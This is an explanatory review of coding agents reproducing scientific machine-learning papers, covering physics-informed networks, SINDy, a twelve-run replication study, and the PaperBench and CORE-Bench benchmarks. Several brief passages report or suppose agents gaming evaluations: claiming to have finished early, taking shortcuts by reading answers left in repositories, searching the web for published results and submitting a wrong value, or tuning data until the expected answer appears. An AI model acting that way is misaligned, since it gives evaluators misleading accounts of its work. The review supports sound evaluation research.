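# Can coding agents reproduce and improve published methods in scientific machine learning?

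## Scientific machine learning, coding agents and what counts as a reproduction

Scientific machine learning applies machine learning to scientific problems, such as solving the equations of fluid flow, forecasting how much carbon a forest will store or predicting the properties of a protein. Researchers often build physical laws or simulations into the model or its training. Their papers mostly report numerical results, and checking one is slow because someone has to obtain or write the code, then train and evaluate the model.

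Coding agents can now attempt this work. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the results over many steps. If agents can rebuild published methods, get the reported results and then improve on them, a good part of computational research could be automated. Where they fail, we can learn something about what research requires beyond writing code.

### Models built on equations and models trained on data

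The best-known way to build an equation into a model is the physics-informed neural network, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced with Burgers' equation as the first example. Burgers' equation is a simplified relative of the equations of fluid flow:

uₜ + u uₓ − (0.01/π) uₓₓ = 0

Here u is the velocity at time t and position x, the subscripts are derivatives, and 0.01/π is the viscosity. The velocity starts as a sine wave and stays at zero at both ends. At about t = 0.4 it has steepened into a sharp front, which is the hard part of the problem.

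The network takes t and x as inputs and gives u as its output. Software can differentiate a neural network with respect to its inputs, so it can also compute the left-hand side of the equation for whatever u the network currently gives. Call that quantity f. For a true solution, f is zero everywhere. Training then minimises

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ |u(tᵢ, xᵢ) − uᵢ|² + (1/M) Σⱼ |f(tⱼ, xⱼ)|²

The first sum is the error at the N data points, which lie on the initial line and the boundaries, where the value uᵢ is known. The second measures how far the predicted solution is from satisfying the equation at M "collocation points" inside the domain, where the true solution is not supplied. With 100 data points and 10,000 collocation points, Raissi and colleagues got a relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the exact solution) of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ after about a minute on one graphics card.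 The companion paper, *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)*, addresses the inverse problem of finding the equation's unknown coefficients from data on the solution.

Other models learn mainly from a dataset, which may come from measurements or simulations. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, which could provide quantum-mechanical accuracy with a fraction of the computation. Another example is the Fourier neural operator, which trains on problems that a conventional solver has already solved. It then maps a new problem, such as flow through a porous material it has not seen, to a solution in a single pass. An agent can often rebuild a physics-informed network from the equation and a few settings,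 but to reproduce a data-trained model it needs the dataset or the means to generate it.

### What the agent does, and three kinds of task

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave agents the source files of four papers but none of the original code. In their workflow, the agent reads the paper and lists the results it has to reproduce, called targets. It restates the method, records an assumption wherever the paper leaves out a detail, writes the code, runs it and fixes what breaks. Then it compares its number with the printed one under an acceptance rule, which sets the criterion and tolerance for a match. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions, memory and limits.

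Much of the work is mundane. The *RECLAIM* benchmark (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to install a paper's software, resolve version conflicts and budget their own GPU time.

How much the agent has to supply itself depends on which artifacts (code, data and trained model weights) were released with the paper. When the code is available, the agent can do a *rerun*, which requires a working environment, some debugging and the judgement to pick an experiment relevant to the claim. If the weights are missing, the agent also has to train the model, which takes compute and adds randomness to the result.

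A *reimplementation* rebuilds the method from the paper without the authors' code. Hans and Bilionis point out that a paper can leave out the sampled training points, the random seeds, the preprocessing conventions and even the plotting rules. The agent has to notice each gap, fill it with a sensible guess and find out whether it was right. Reruns and reimplementations are both reproductions because both aim at a published result.

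Improving on a method is a different task from reproducing it. The agent may change the method in any way, and it succeeds by getting a better score. It therefore needs ideas, and the evaluators need a sound way to score them, usually a baseline they have rerun themselves and test data the agent never sees. Skill at one task doesn't establish skill at the other. As Salunkhe and colleagues note, a benchmark that rewards any high-scoring solution doesn't show whether an agent can follow a prescribed method and get the reported result.

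### Why a faithful attempt can miss the printed number

An agent could implement the Burgers network exactly as described and still get an error many times larger than 6.7 × 10⁻⁴. Raissi and colleagues' own results make this plausible. They repeated the experiment with different numbers of points. With 100 data points, the relative error was 0.27 at 4,000 collocation points, 0.0072 at 6,000, 0.00068 at 7,000 and 0.0022 at 8,000. More points generally reduce the error, so the threefold rise from 7,000 to 8,000 is more likely due to chance than to the extra points. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the original physics-informed network work in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* and found single-run figures throughout.

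Results can vary with the seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so fixes the network's initial weights and often its training points. *SPARK* (2026) cites earlier work in which the equation part of the loss varied tenfold across seeds, for a related kind of network on the Navier–Stokes equations. With the new method in *SPARK*, the velocity error varied by less than a factor of two over eight seeds. In that method, the seed sets only the starting values of the trainable parameters, while the functions that represent the solution stay fixed. Sensitivity to the seed therefore depends partly on the method, so one tolerance for judging reproductions won't suit every paper.

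The choice of collocation points also affects error. In *Adaptive Collocation Point Strategies For Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2025), randomly drawn points gave a mean relative error of 0.284 on Burgers' equation, with a standard deviation of 0.165. In *Investigating Guiding Information for Adaptive Collocation Point Sampling in PINNs* (2024), points from the Hammersley algorithm gave consistently lower error on the same equation than uniformly random points. A paper that reports only the number of points therefore omits an important detail. When Hans and Bilionis had an agent replicate one paper three times, the agent's errors on a single Burgers coefficient were 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%.

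Solver settings can change a result even if the network is identical. For a second example, the Schrödinger equation, Raissi and colleagues computed their reference solution with a conventional solver, using 256 Fourier modes and a time step of roughly a millionth. Someone who uses a coarser grid will compare the network against a slightly different reference solution.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook and can affect error more than published improvements do. Huang and colleagues describe an independent test of the Fourier neural operator on the original datasets. The operator's errors were 1.3 to 2.2 times the published ones with normalised outputs (rescaled to a standard range) and 1.5 to 4.5 times without normalisation. The test also used coarser grids on two of the three problems and a different prediction target on the third, so normalisation explains only part of the gap.

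Hardware can also change the results. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the partial sums depends on the chip and sometimes changes from run to run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip draw three different random sequences from the same seed, so a published seed is of limited use on another machine.

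The rounding differences start out tiny. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues summed a million double-precision numbers in shuffled order, the totals differed by a few parts in a quadrillion. But training repeats its arithmetic many thousands of times, which can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model. In preliminary tests on neural models of interatomic forces, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that the predicted forces varied even with identical inputs, and by more than would be acceptable in a traditional quantum-mechanical program.

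Some mismatches with published results are deliberate. *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws* (2026) compares a new method with three older ones, rebuilt with shared settings wherever the methods allow, and warns readers not to expect the original numbers. This is good practice for a fair comparison, but it means the literature can contain several honestly reported values for the same method on the same problem.

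Running a paper's original code does not always reproduce its reported results. Huang and colleagues reran a published operator network, GON, with its original code, architectures and error measure, using three seeds. On every non-trivial case, the mean squared error was 1.8 to 40 times the published value. Their reimplementation of the Fourier neural operator, however, reached 0.6 to 0.7 times the reported error on porous flow. Requiring an exact match would reject a lot of honest work, while allowing a fortyfold gap would accept incorrect implementations. Much of the disagreement about how well agents reproduce papers arises because evaluators accept different-sized gaps.

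### How often people succeed

The usual human comparison is Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement 255 machine learning papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He reproduced 162 (63.5%). He counted a paper as reproduced only if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. For large speedups, he accepted a result of the same order of magnitude, such as 300-fold for a claimed 700-fold. As a last resort, he accepted results within 10% of the published numbers.

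Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. As he remembers it, the failures came from ambiguous notation, missing steps and unreported settings that mattered. Authors could often fill these gaps. He wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only 1 of the other 24. He admits that a reply may also have kept him motivated. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. His longest successful effort took four and a half years, on and off.

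Raff's 63.5% is a poor standard for judging agents. He made all the attempts himself and chose the papers partly for a software library he was writing, so they included popular algorithms that were explained in lecture notes. The figure reflects few if any of the difficulties specific to scientific models, such as generating reference solutions. Raff also had years to work and could write to the authors, while an agent given only the paper has no one to ask.

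### Why a matched number can support a weak claim

Reproducing a result doesn't show that the original experiment was fair. In scientific machine learning, the clearest evidence of this problem comes from McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They looked for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or computing requirements with those of a standard numerical method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

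McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because a conventional solver can also run much faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. The conventional method must also be efficient for that problem. When they redid ten results with stronger baselines, the conventional method did better in seven. The most-cited article in the review had reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times. The second most-cited had reported a solver 24 times faster than the standard method, but it was 10 times slower than a stronger baseline.

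An agent could reproduce that 24-fold speedup perfectly, weak baseline included, and earn full marks under any acceptance rule based on the printed number.

Selective reporting makes the problem worse. McGreivy and Hakim left physics-informed networks out of the main review because these networks are known to be slower than standard solvers when the task is simply to solve a given equation. They used them instead as a natural experiment to study selective reporting. Of the 76 articles in the main review that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 80% mentioned relative efficiency in the abstract, compared with 8% of a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed networks. The review covers only fluid-related equations, its search ended in April 2023, and its judgments about which solvers count as efficient rest on McGreivy and Hakim's expertise. But they gave articles the benefit of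 the doubt when unsure, so the 79% figure doesn't look exaggerated.

Later work has mostly built on the critique. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) uses it to illustrate exaggerated claims, and *FD-Bench* (2025) offers a common benchmark for fairer comparisons in fluid simulation. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) partly challenges the critique. It concerns cases in which a learned solver is more accurate than the data it trained on, so a conventional solver's accuracy would not be the upper limit.

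Huang and colleagues provide the fullest follow-up, which includes the time needed to generate data and train the model. In the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, a single query ran about 440 times faster than the conventional solver. With roughly 12 hours of data generation and training included, the paper's showcase application was about 1.5 times faster overall. Huang and colleagues also timed the operator against a well-tuned solver on porous flow. For errors below 1%, the operator saved time only after about 31,000 queries. This test covered one two-dimensional problem and used an untuned operator, but it favoured the operator by running it on a graphics card and the solver on a single processor core.

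Huang and colleagues rank evidence in five levels, from weakest to strongest: training loss, error against an independent reference, error under changed conditions, a cost-matched comparison with a tuned conventional method, and evidence from real use. Most of the numbers that an agent is given to reproduce probably belong to the lowest two levels. The ranking does not cover claims about what a model has learned. For example, GON is meant to learn an equation's Green's function, which is its response to a single point source. On a test problem built to check this, the model's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷, but the function inside it was neither symmetric nor zero at the boundary, and a true Green's function for that problem must be both. An agent could therefore reproduce the model's accuracy exactly without testing whether it had learned the Green's function.

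Improvement tasks have the same weakness. Even if an agent halves the error of a published neural solver, a tuned conventional method may still be the better choice, and the agent won't find out unless the task includes one.

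## A case study: four papers on physical systems, each replicated three times

In July 2026, Hans and Bilionis published the study of four papers mentioned above. A coding agent replicated each paper three times, starting from scratch each time. All twelve runs finished, and the agent matched all 158 of the targets it had listed. The repeated runs also show how much the outcome varies when the paper, prompts and tools stay the same.

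### The four papers

Two of the four papers are the ones on physics-informed networks described earlier. Part I reports four main errors. The largest is 0.7%, for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how an alloy separates into phases. For two of these results, Raissi and colleagues used a variant of the method that covers most of the time interval in a single step. It uses a Runge–Kutta scheme, a standard way to advance an equation in time by computing intermediate stages, with up to 500 stages.

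In Part II, the data are values of the solution at scattered points, and training adjusts the equation's unknown coefficients together with the network's weights. With 2,000 points from Burgers' equation, Raissi and colleagues recovered the viscosity to within 0.469%. For flow past a cylinder, they used 5,000 velocity measurements, about 1% of their simulated data, and recovered the viscosity to within 4.67%.

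The third paper also looks for equations in data, but it doesn't assume their form. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a method they call sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy. It relies on the fact that many physical laws contain only a few terms. The user records the state of a system at many moments (X) and its rates of change (Ẋ), then builds a large table Θ(X) whose columns are candidate terms such as x, y, x² and xy. The task is to find coefficients Ξ, nearly all of them zero, such that

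Ẋ = Θ(X) Ξ

Ordinary least squares would give every candidate term at least a small coefficient. SINDy sets every coefficient below a cutoff to zero, refits the others and repeats until the coefficients stop changing.

One of the examples is the Lorenz system, three short equations that produce chaotic motion:

ẋ = 10(y − x)
ẏ = x(28 − z) − y
ż = xy − (8/3)z

Polynomials up to the fifth degree in three variables give 56 candidate terms per equation, or 168 coefficients across the three equations, of which only seven should be non-zero. Brunton and colleagues found the right seven, with values within 0.03% of the true ones. A replication therefore has to recover both the values and the set of non-zero terms, known as the sparse support.

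The fourth paper is about uncertainty. A physics-informed network returns one solution, with no indication of how far to trust it. Information field theory instead spreads probability over all the functions that could describe a physical quantity, such as the temperature along a rod. Such a function is called a field. Alberts and Bilionis (2023), in *Physics-informed Information Field Theory for Modeling Physical Systems With Uncertainty Quantification*, put the physics into the prior, which is the probability of each field φ before any measurements:

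p(φ) ∝ exp(−β U[φ])

U is an energy that is lowest when φ satisfies the governing equation. If the equation has no natural energy, the squared violation of the equation can take its place. The number β expresses trust in the equation. Measurements d then enter through Bayes' rule:

p(φ | d) ∝ exp(−ℓ(d, φ) − β U[φ])

where ℓ grows as φ moves away from the measurements. When β is large, the probability concentrates on fields that satisfy the equation. When β is zero, the physics drops out and only the data matter. Alberts and Bilionis show that the physics-informed network is a special case: represent φ by a neural network, keep only the single most probable field, and the usual loss comes back.

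This method is easy to reimplement incorrectly when the equation contains unknown coefficients. The constant that normalises the prior then depends on those coefficients, and code that ignores the constant will sample from the wrong distribution. Alberts and Bilionis avoid computing it by drawing samples both with and without the data and using the difference between the two averages. An agent that missed this step could still produce a plausible plot.

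Hans and Bilionis chose these papers because they require different kinds of evidence: solution errors, coefficients, sparse supports and the shapes of probability distributions. The selection wasn't random, and Bilionis is an author of the fourth paper.

### The workflow, step by step

An agent told only to replicate a paper can lose track of its progress over several hours, or claim success on weak evidence. Hans and Bilionis's workflow, Paper-replication, addresses both problems by making the agent keep its records in a folder called the workspace. They packaged the workflow as a "skill", a set of instructions and scripts that a coding agent loads. The instructions contain no scientific advice about any particular paper.

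The agent starts from the LaTeX source, the text files that generate the paper. It inventories the figures, appendices and data references, then lists the paper's computational claims as targets. A file called the reproduction matrix records where each target appears in the paper, its current status and how the agent will judge it.

Next, the agent has to reconstruct the method in writing, including the equations, algorithms and a plan for the code. It can't mark any target as matched until it has done so. It also records how it tested each assumption about a missing detail and the evidence for its final choice.

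The agent then works on one target at a time. It runs every substantial computation through a run recorder, which saves the command, the times, any error messages and a hash of each output file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). Failed runs stay on record. When a run produces a candidate result, the agent adds a provenance record, which identifies the code, settings and random seed used and cites the passages or equations in the paper that justify the code. This record is meant to stop the agent from using a method other than the paper's to get an answer that looks right.

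The evidence for a target has five parts: the output, the successful run that produced it, the provenance record, a comparison with the paper, and the place where the result appears in the agent's final report. The comparison follows an acceptance rule, which the agent has to write down before it judges the output. If the paper states a tolerance, the agent uses it. Otherwise the agent picks a convention and gives a reason. The rules come in four types:

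- A numeric rule sets a maximum discrepancy, for instance in a coefficient or a solution error.
- A distributional rule compares properties such as the mean, the spread or the number of peaks, because two correct samplers won't draw identical samples.
- A structural rule describes a pattern that the result must show, such as a particular sparse support.
- A visual rule compares two figures, for claims that concern how something looks.

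Scripts then check the records and reject any purely visual comparison for a numeric or distributional target, as well as any output whose hash matches a figure from the paper. Hans and Bilionis concede that an altered copy could pass the hash check, though they saw no copying in these runs.

The last step is the completion gate:

complete = (specification check passes) and (progress check passes) and (report check passes) and (every target is matched) and (no target is still active) and (the report PDF exists)

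A run may also end with a documented failure to reproduce something, but the workspace then stays incomplete.

### Results of the twelve runs

The agent was OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4 at the "Extra High" reasoning setting. It ran from a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and could send jobs to a cluster at Purdue University, where each GPU node has eight H100s. It used the cluster only for some of the physics-informed network targets. Each run began with one prompt, followed by a fixed queue of ten more to reopen the workspace, check its status and continue. The runs shared no code or results.

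| Paper | Targets in each run | Estimated median hours (95% interval) | Superseded executions, all runs | Scalar checks inside the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed networks, Part I | 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 (2.5–9.9) | 11 | 11 of 12 |
| Physics-informed networks, Part II | 9, 9, 15 | 6.9 (3.0–13.4) | 10 | 23 of 24 |
| SINDy | 20, 20, 20 | 1.9 (1.0–4.3) | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Information field theory | 8, 8, 25 | 2.2 (1.1–4.4) | 3 | no scalar claims |

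The runs actually took between 1.2 and 13.0 hours, including waiting and writing the report. Times for the same paper typically differed by about a factor of two.

"Superseded" executions are computations that failed or that the agent later replaced, usually because it had missed a detail or guessed wrongly. There were 25, including 21 in the two physics-informed network papers. All 11 superseded executions in Part I came from one run, which had 71 executions, while the other two runs had 12 each and none superseded. Hans and Bilionis sensibly decline to conclude that the two physics-informed papers are harder to replicate.

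The number of targets also varied between runs on the same paper. For information field theory, one run listed 25 targets and the other two listed 8 each, because the first counted each panel of a composite figure separately. This is mostly a difference in counting, but it makes the total of 158 rather arbitrary. Using the smallest count for each paper in all three of its runs would have given a total of 135, and using the largest would have given 204.

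The difference on Part II matters more. One run listed 15 targets instead of 9 because it included claims from the appendix. Hans and Bilionis attribute this to how the agent divided the paper rather than to unfinished work, and they are right by the workflow's definition. But under that definition, two runs could pass the gate without listing claims that the third run included as targets.

The runs also did not always agree on what would count as a match. Hans and Bilionis compared 50 claims across runs and checked whether all three runs had used the same type of acceptance rule. The runs had done so for 19 of 20 claims in SINDy and 8 of 11 in information field theory, but only 4 of 8 in Part I and 5 of 11 in Part II. In the last two papers, the agent sometimes treated a claim as a number to match and sometimes as a pattern to show.

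### Measuring accuracy with fixed thresholds

Hans and Bilionis therefore added a check that doesn't depend on the agent's rules. They picked 13 quantities: four solution errors from Part I, eight coefficient errors from Part II and the coefficient error for the Lorenz system. They set a threshold for each, based on the accuracy reported in the paper, and kept it fixed across runs. Across the three runs, 37 of the 39 values fell within their thresholds.

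To put different quantities on one scale, they computed the "headroom":

h = log₁₀(threshold / discrepancy)

Zero means that the result sits exactly on the threshold. A positive value means that it is inside, and each additional unit means a discrepancy ten times smaller. (A small floor on the discrepancy keeps an exact match from getting infinite headroom.)

The error threshold for viscosity, the Burgers coefficient mentioned earlier, is 10%. In the run with an error of 7.3%, the headroom is log₁₀(10/7.3) = log₁₀(1.37) = 0.14. The table shows the other two runs, followed by the two checks that failed.

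| Quantity | Agent's error | Threshold | Headroom | Error in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers viscosity | 7.3% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.469% |
| Burgers viscosity | 0.14% | 10% | 1.85 | 0.469% |
| Burgers viscosity | 0.014% | 10% | 2.85 | 0.469% |
| Schrödinger solution | 4.8% | 1% | −0.68 | 0.197% |
| Navier–Stokes viscosity | 16.4% | 10% | −0.21 | 4.67% (5.70% with noisy data) |

All three Burgers runs pass, but the largest error is about 500 times the smallest. One run's error is 16 times that of the original paper, while the other two have lower errors than the paper, one by a factor of more than 30. A reader who saw only one run might suspect a bug if it was the worst, or think the agent had improved the method if it was the best.

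The Schrödinger failure is the more serious of the two. Its error of 4.8% is about 24 times the published one, compared with about three times for Navier–Stokes. The other two runs had errors below 1% on the Schrödinger problem.

The average headroom across a paper's checks was 0.51 for Part I, 1.75 for Part II and 0.42 for SINDy, which means a typical discrepancy was about 3, 57 and 2.6 times smaller than its threshold, respectively. Part II was also the least consistent, with discrepancies that typically changed by a factor of about 14 from run to run. Hans and Bilionis used a statistical model of these results to estimate the chance that a further check would pass. The estimates were 79% for Part I, 90% for Part II and 73% for SINDy. The SINDy estimate is low even though all three of its checks passed, presumably because three checks of a single quantity provide little evidence.

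How impressive 37 out of 39 is depends on the thresholds, which vary in strictness. The 1% threshold for Part I is 15 times the published error for Burgers' equation but only 1.4 times that for Allen–Cahn. The 10% threshold for Part II looks generous. Hans and Bilionis chose it because the paper tests its method with up to 10% noise in the data, though they acknowledge that noise in the data isn't the same as error in a coefficient. They also note that the paper's errors on clean data are below 5%. With a 5% threshold, the 7.3% run would have failed too.

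On the other hand, the method itself is erratic. Raissi and colleagues report an error of 13.9% in the Burgers viscosity when they train on 500 clean points instead of 2,000, and 84% in one noisy case. So a 16.4% error on a related problem doesn't necessarily mean the agent's code was wrong.

### Claims without a number to check

The 13 quantities cover at most about a quarter of the claims in the four papers. For the rest, the evidence is the agent's own comparison.

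Some of these comparisons are fairly demanding. On SINDy, the agent recovered the exact sparse support for every system in every run, and a single spurious term would have broken the match. On information field theory, all three runs reproduced the main claims. The distribution narrowed as β grew. An Allen–Cahn problem with more than one possible solution gave exactly two peaks. In a problem with two unknown coefficients, the data determined the diffusion coefficient but not the reaction coefficient.

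The results are weaker for the tables in the two physics-informed network papers. The agent's versions kept the reported patterns even where individual numbers differed, but some of the original columns hardly have a pattern. With 10% noise, the error in Raissi and colleagues' estimate of the Burgers viscosity goes from 4.1% to 14.5%, then 3.2%, then 6.4% as the number of data points rises from 500 to 2,000. It is hard to say what would count as a faithful reproduction of that sequence.

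The clearest gap is in SINDy's largest example, the wake behind a cylinder. Brunton and colleagues simulated the flow with 292,500 numbers describing each moment, then compressed it to three coordinates using proper orthogonal decomposition, which finds the flow patterns that carry the most energy. Two coordinates describe the oscillation of the wake, and the third describes the slow shift in the average flow. SINDy then found a model of these coordinates with no terms beyond quadratic ones. The result was notable because fluid dynamicists had taken about 30 years to work out the form of that model.

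The paper prints the model's coefficients, but the agent could not verify them because the paper's materials include neither the simulated trajectories, in full or compressed form, nor the preprocessing conventions. The coefficients depend on those conventions. For example, doubling the scale of all three coordinates halves every quadratic coefficient. The agent's match is therefore limited to the model's quadratic form and the shape of its trajectories.

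Even the quadratic form depends on the choice of data. When Brunton and colleagues left out the trajectories that start away from the final oscillation, SINDy returned an incorrect model with cubic terms. An agent that has read the paper could keep adjusting its data until the expected quadratic form appears. The paper also gives the earlier theoretical model of the wake, which has the same quadratic form. If an agent generated its data from those equations, finding quadratic terms would prove very little.

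A smaller example in the same paper, the Hopf normal form, has a similar problem. The Hopf normal form is a standard model of how a steady system starts to oscillate. Brunton and colleagues recovered the right terms from noisy data, but their cubic coefficients were off by almost 8%. They don't state the noise level, the parameter values they sampled or the settings they used to smooth the derivatives. An agent can't reproduce the 8% error without guessing the noise level, and different guesses would give different errors.

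### How much weight the headline can bear

The agent got all twelve workspaces through the gate, using targets it had chosen and acceptance rules it had written itself. A run counts as complete only when every listed target is matched, so the score of 158 out of 158 follows from the twelve runs being complete and is not additional evidence.

The Schrödinger and Navier–Stokes results both failed their checks, yet both count as matched in the agent's workspaces. The scripts can confirm that a rule exists, that it has the right type and that the records agree with one another, but they can't check whether a tolerance makes scientific sense.

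Hans and Bilionis call a workspace complete when every target on its list has evidence that passes the checks. They acknowledge that this doesn't mean the agent replicated everything in the paper, that a matched number equals the printed one, or that the agent's code is the only implementation consistent with the text. They present the workflow as a way to make a replication inspectable, and they released all twelve workspaces, so readers can examine the evidence for any match.

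The fixed-threshold checks are better evidence of ability than the completion rate, because the agent didn't set those thresholds. They suggest that GPT-5.4 could rebuild these methods and usually get an error of the right size, though it sometimes clearly missed. They don't show how much the workflow contributed. Hans and Bilionis didn't test the same agent with a plain prompt, so it might have done nearly as well without the target lists and provenance records. They also tested only one agent, one model and one reasoning setting, so the results are a poor guide to the limits of newer models.

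The choice of papers probably made the task easier. Brunton and colleagues print the core of their algorithm in fewer than a dozen lines of Matlab, and Raissi and colleagues print the Python that defines the Burgers network. The data for the physics-informed networks are also public, although the agent still had to draw its own training points and add its own noise. Complete code for the Brunton and Raissi papers has been on GitHub since 2017, and Alberts and Bilionis released code that reproduces all their results. The agent was barred from using author code, but GPT-5.4 may have learned from such code in training, and detecting memorised code takes a separate test. An obscure paper whose code was never released would be considerably harder, and these twelve runs don't show how the agent would do on one.

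## Benchmarks built from general machine-learning papers

In Hans and Bilionis's study, the agent picked its own targets and wrote its own acceptance rules. In a benchmark, the designers make those decisions. Before any run starts, they decide which results count, which artifacts the agent gets, how much time and compute it can use, and how its work is graded. Changing one of these can move the same agent's score by tens of percentage points.

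PaperBench, CORE-Bench and RECLAIM differ on nearly all of these points. Most of their papers are not about physical systems, but the grading problems are the same.

### Partial credit for rebuilding a paper

OpenAI released *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. It uses 20 papers selected as Spotlights or Orals at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One studies why physics-informed networks are hard to train, and two others estimate a simulator's unknown parameters from data.

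The agent gets the paper and a short list of clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It must submit a repository containing a script that produces the paper's results. The evaluators copy the repository to a clean machine with a single A10, a modest graphics processor, and run the script. This separates numbers the code computes from those the agent typed into a file. The agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most attempts included only a small part of the paper's experiments.

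A rubric then breaks the paper down into a tree of requirements. The root is the whole paper, its branches are the main contributions, and the leaves are specific enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Writing a rubric took several weeks per paper, with one of the paper's authors helping. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, and the agent never sees them. Each leaf is pass or fail and belongs to one of three types:

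- Code development: the source code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- Execution: the script actually ran that part.
- Result match: the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

A finding need not be a number. One result-match leaf requires only that removing a certain term lowers the average score in every setup.

Every leaf and branch has a weight that reflects its importance. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

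score = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of each item directly below and wᵢ is its weight. The same calculation continues up the tree to the root.

Suppose a small rubric for the Burgers network described earlier has one branch for the main experiment, with weight 2, and another for the study of how error depends on the number of collocation points, with weight 1. An agent writes correct code for both but runs only the main experiment and gets an error far from the published value.

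| Branch | Leaf | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Network and loss implemented | 1 | 1 |
| Main experiment | Training run completed | 1 | 1 |
| Main experiment | Published error matched | 2 | 0 |
| Collocation study | Loop over point counts implemented | 1 | 1 |
| Collocation study | All settings run | 1 | 0 |
| Collocation study | Published trend matched | 2 | 0 |

The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 50%, and the collocation study scores (1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 25%. The whole paper scores (2 × 50% + 1 × 25%)/3, or about 42%, even though the agent reproduced none of the published results. The same attempt would score 28% if each of the two result leaves had weight 4 instead of 2, and 100% if the rubric graded only the code.

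Starace and colleagues chose partial credit so that scores could rise gradually as agents improved. They also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the rubric items about code and doesn't run the submission. With the same harness, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48), so a good Code-Dev score is a poor guide to whether the code would give the right results.

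A language model grades the attempts, because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders. In the main experiment, each agent had up to 12 hours per paper and three attempts. Starace and colleagues also tested three of the models with a modified harness that prevented them from finishing early and prompted them to work in small steps.

| Model | Standard harness | Modified harness |
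|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | – |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are outdated, but it still matters that changing the harness reversed the order of the top two. Most of the models had been stopping early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem they couldn't solve, and the modified harness made them continue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not often stopped early, and the new prompts seem to have suited it less well. Tripling o1's time to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

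To compare o1 with humans, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. On a subset of three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score then barely moved, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours.

This comparison favours the humans somewhat, because it takes the best of three people on each paper but the average of o1's runs. The participants also worked on papers they felt confident about and could use AI assistants. Still, qualified people with two days per paper scored 41.4%, so 100% is not a realistic standard. Starace and colleagues wouldn't expect even the papers' original code to get full marks, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

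### Rerunning code that already works

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether agents can rerun a paper's published code. Its tasks come from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish their code with the data and software it needs. Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code ran and gave the right results when they checked it. The test set has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

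In the Hard version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README, but no instructions for building the environment or running the program. It must then answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients had the highest median value of a heart measurement.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to run a classifier and report a standard measure of its accuracy. The program crashed because the path to the working folder was longer than the 108 bytes the operating system allows for a certain kind of connection between processes. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, found the cause, changed one setting so that the data loaded in a single process, and got the right answer. In another harness, CORE-Agent, the same model found that broken links had left the data folder empty. It searched the web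 for the original paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a value from the wrong experiment.

By 2026 the best agents had nearly reached the maximum score on the Hard version, which prompted Nadgir and colleagues to read the agents' logs. They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong reference answers and questions no agent could have answered. In 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file left in the repository. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

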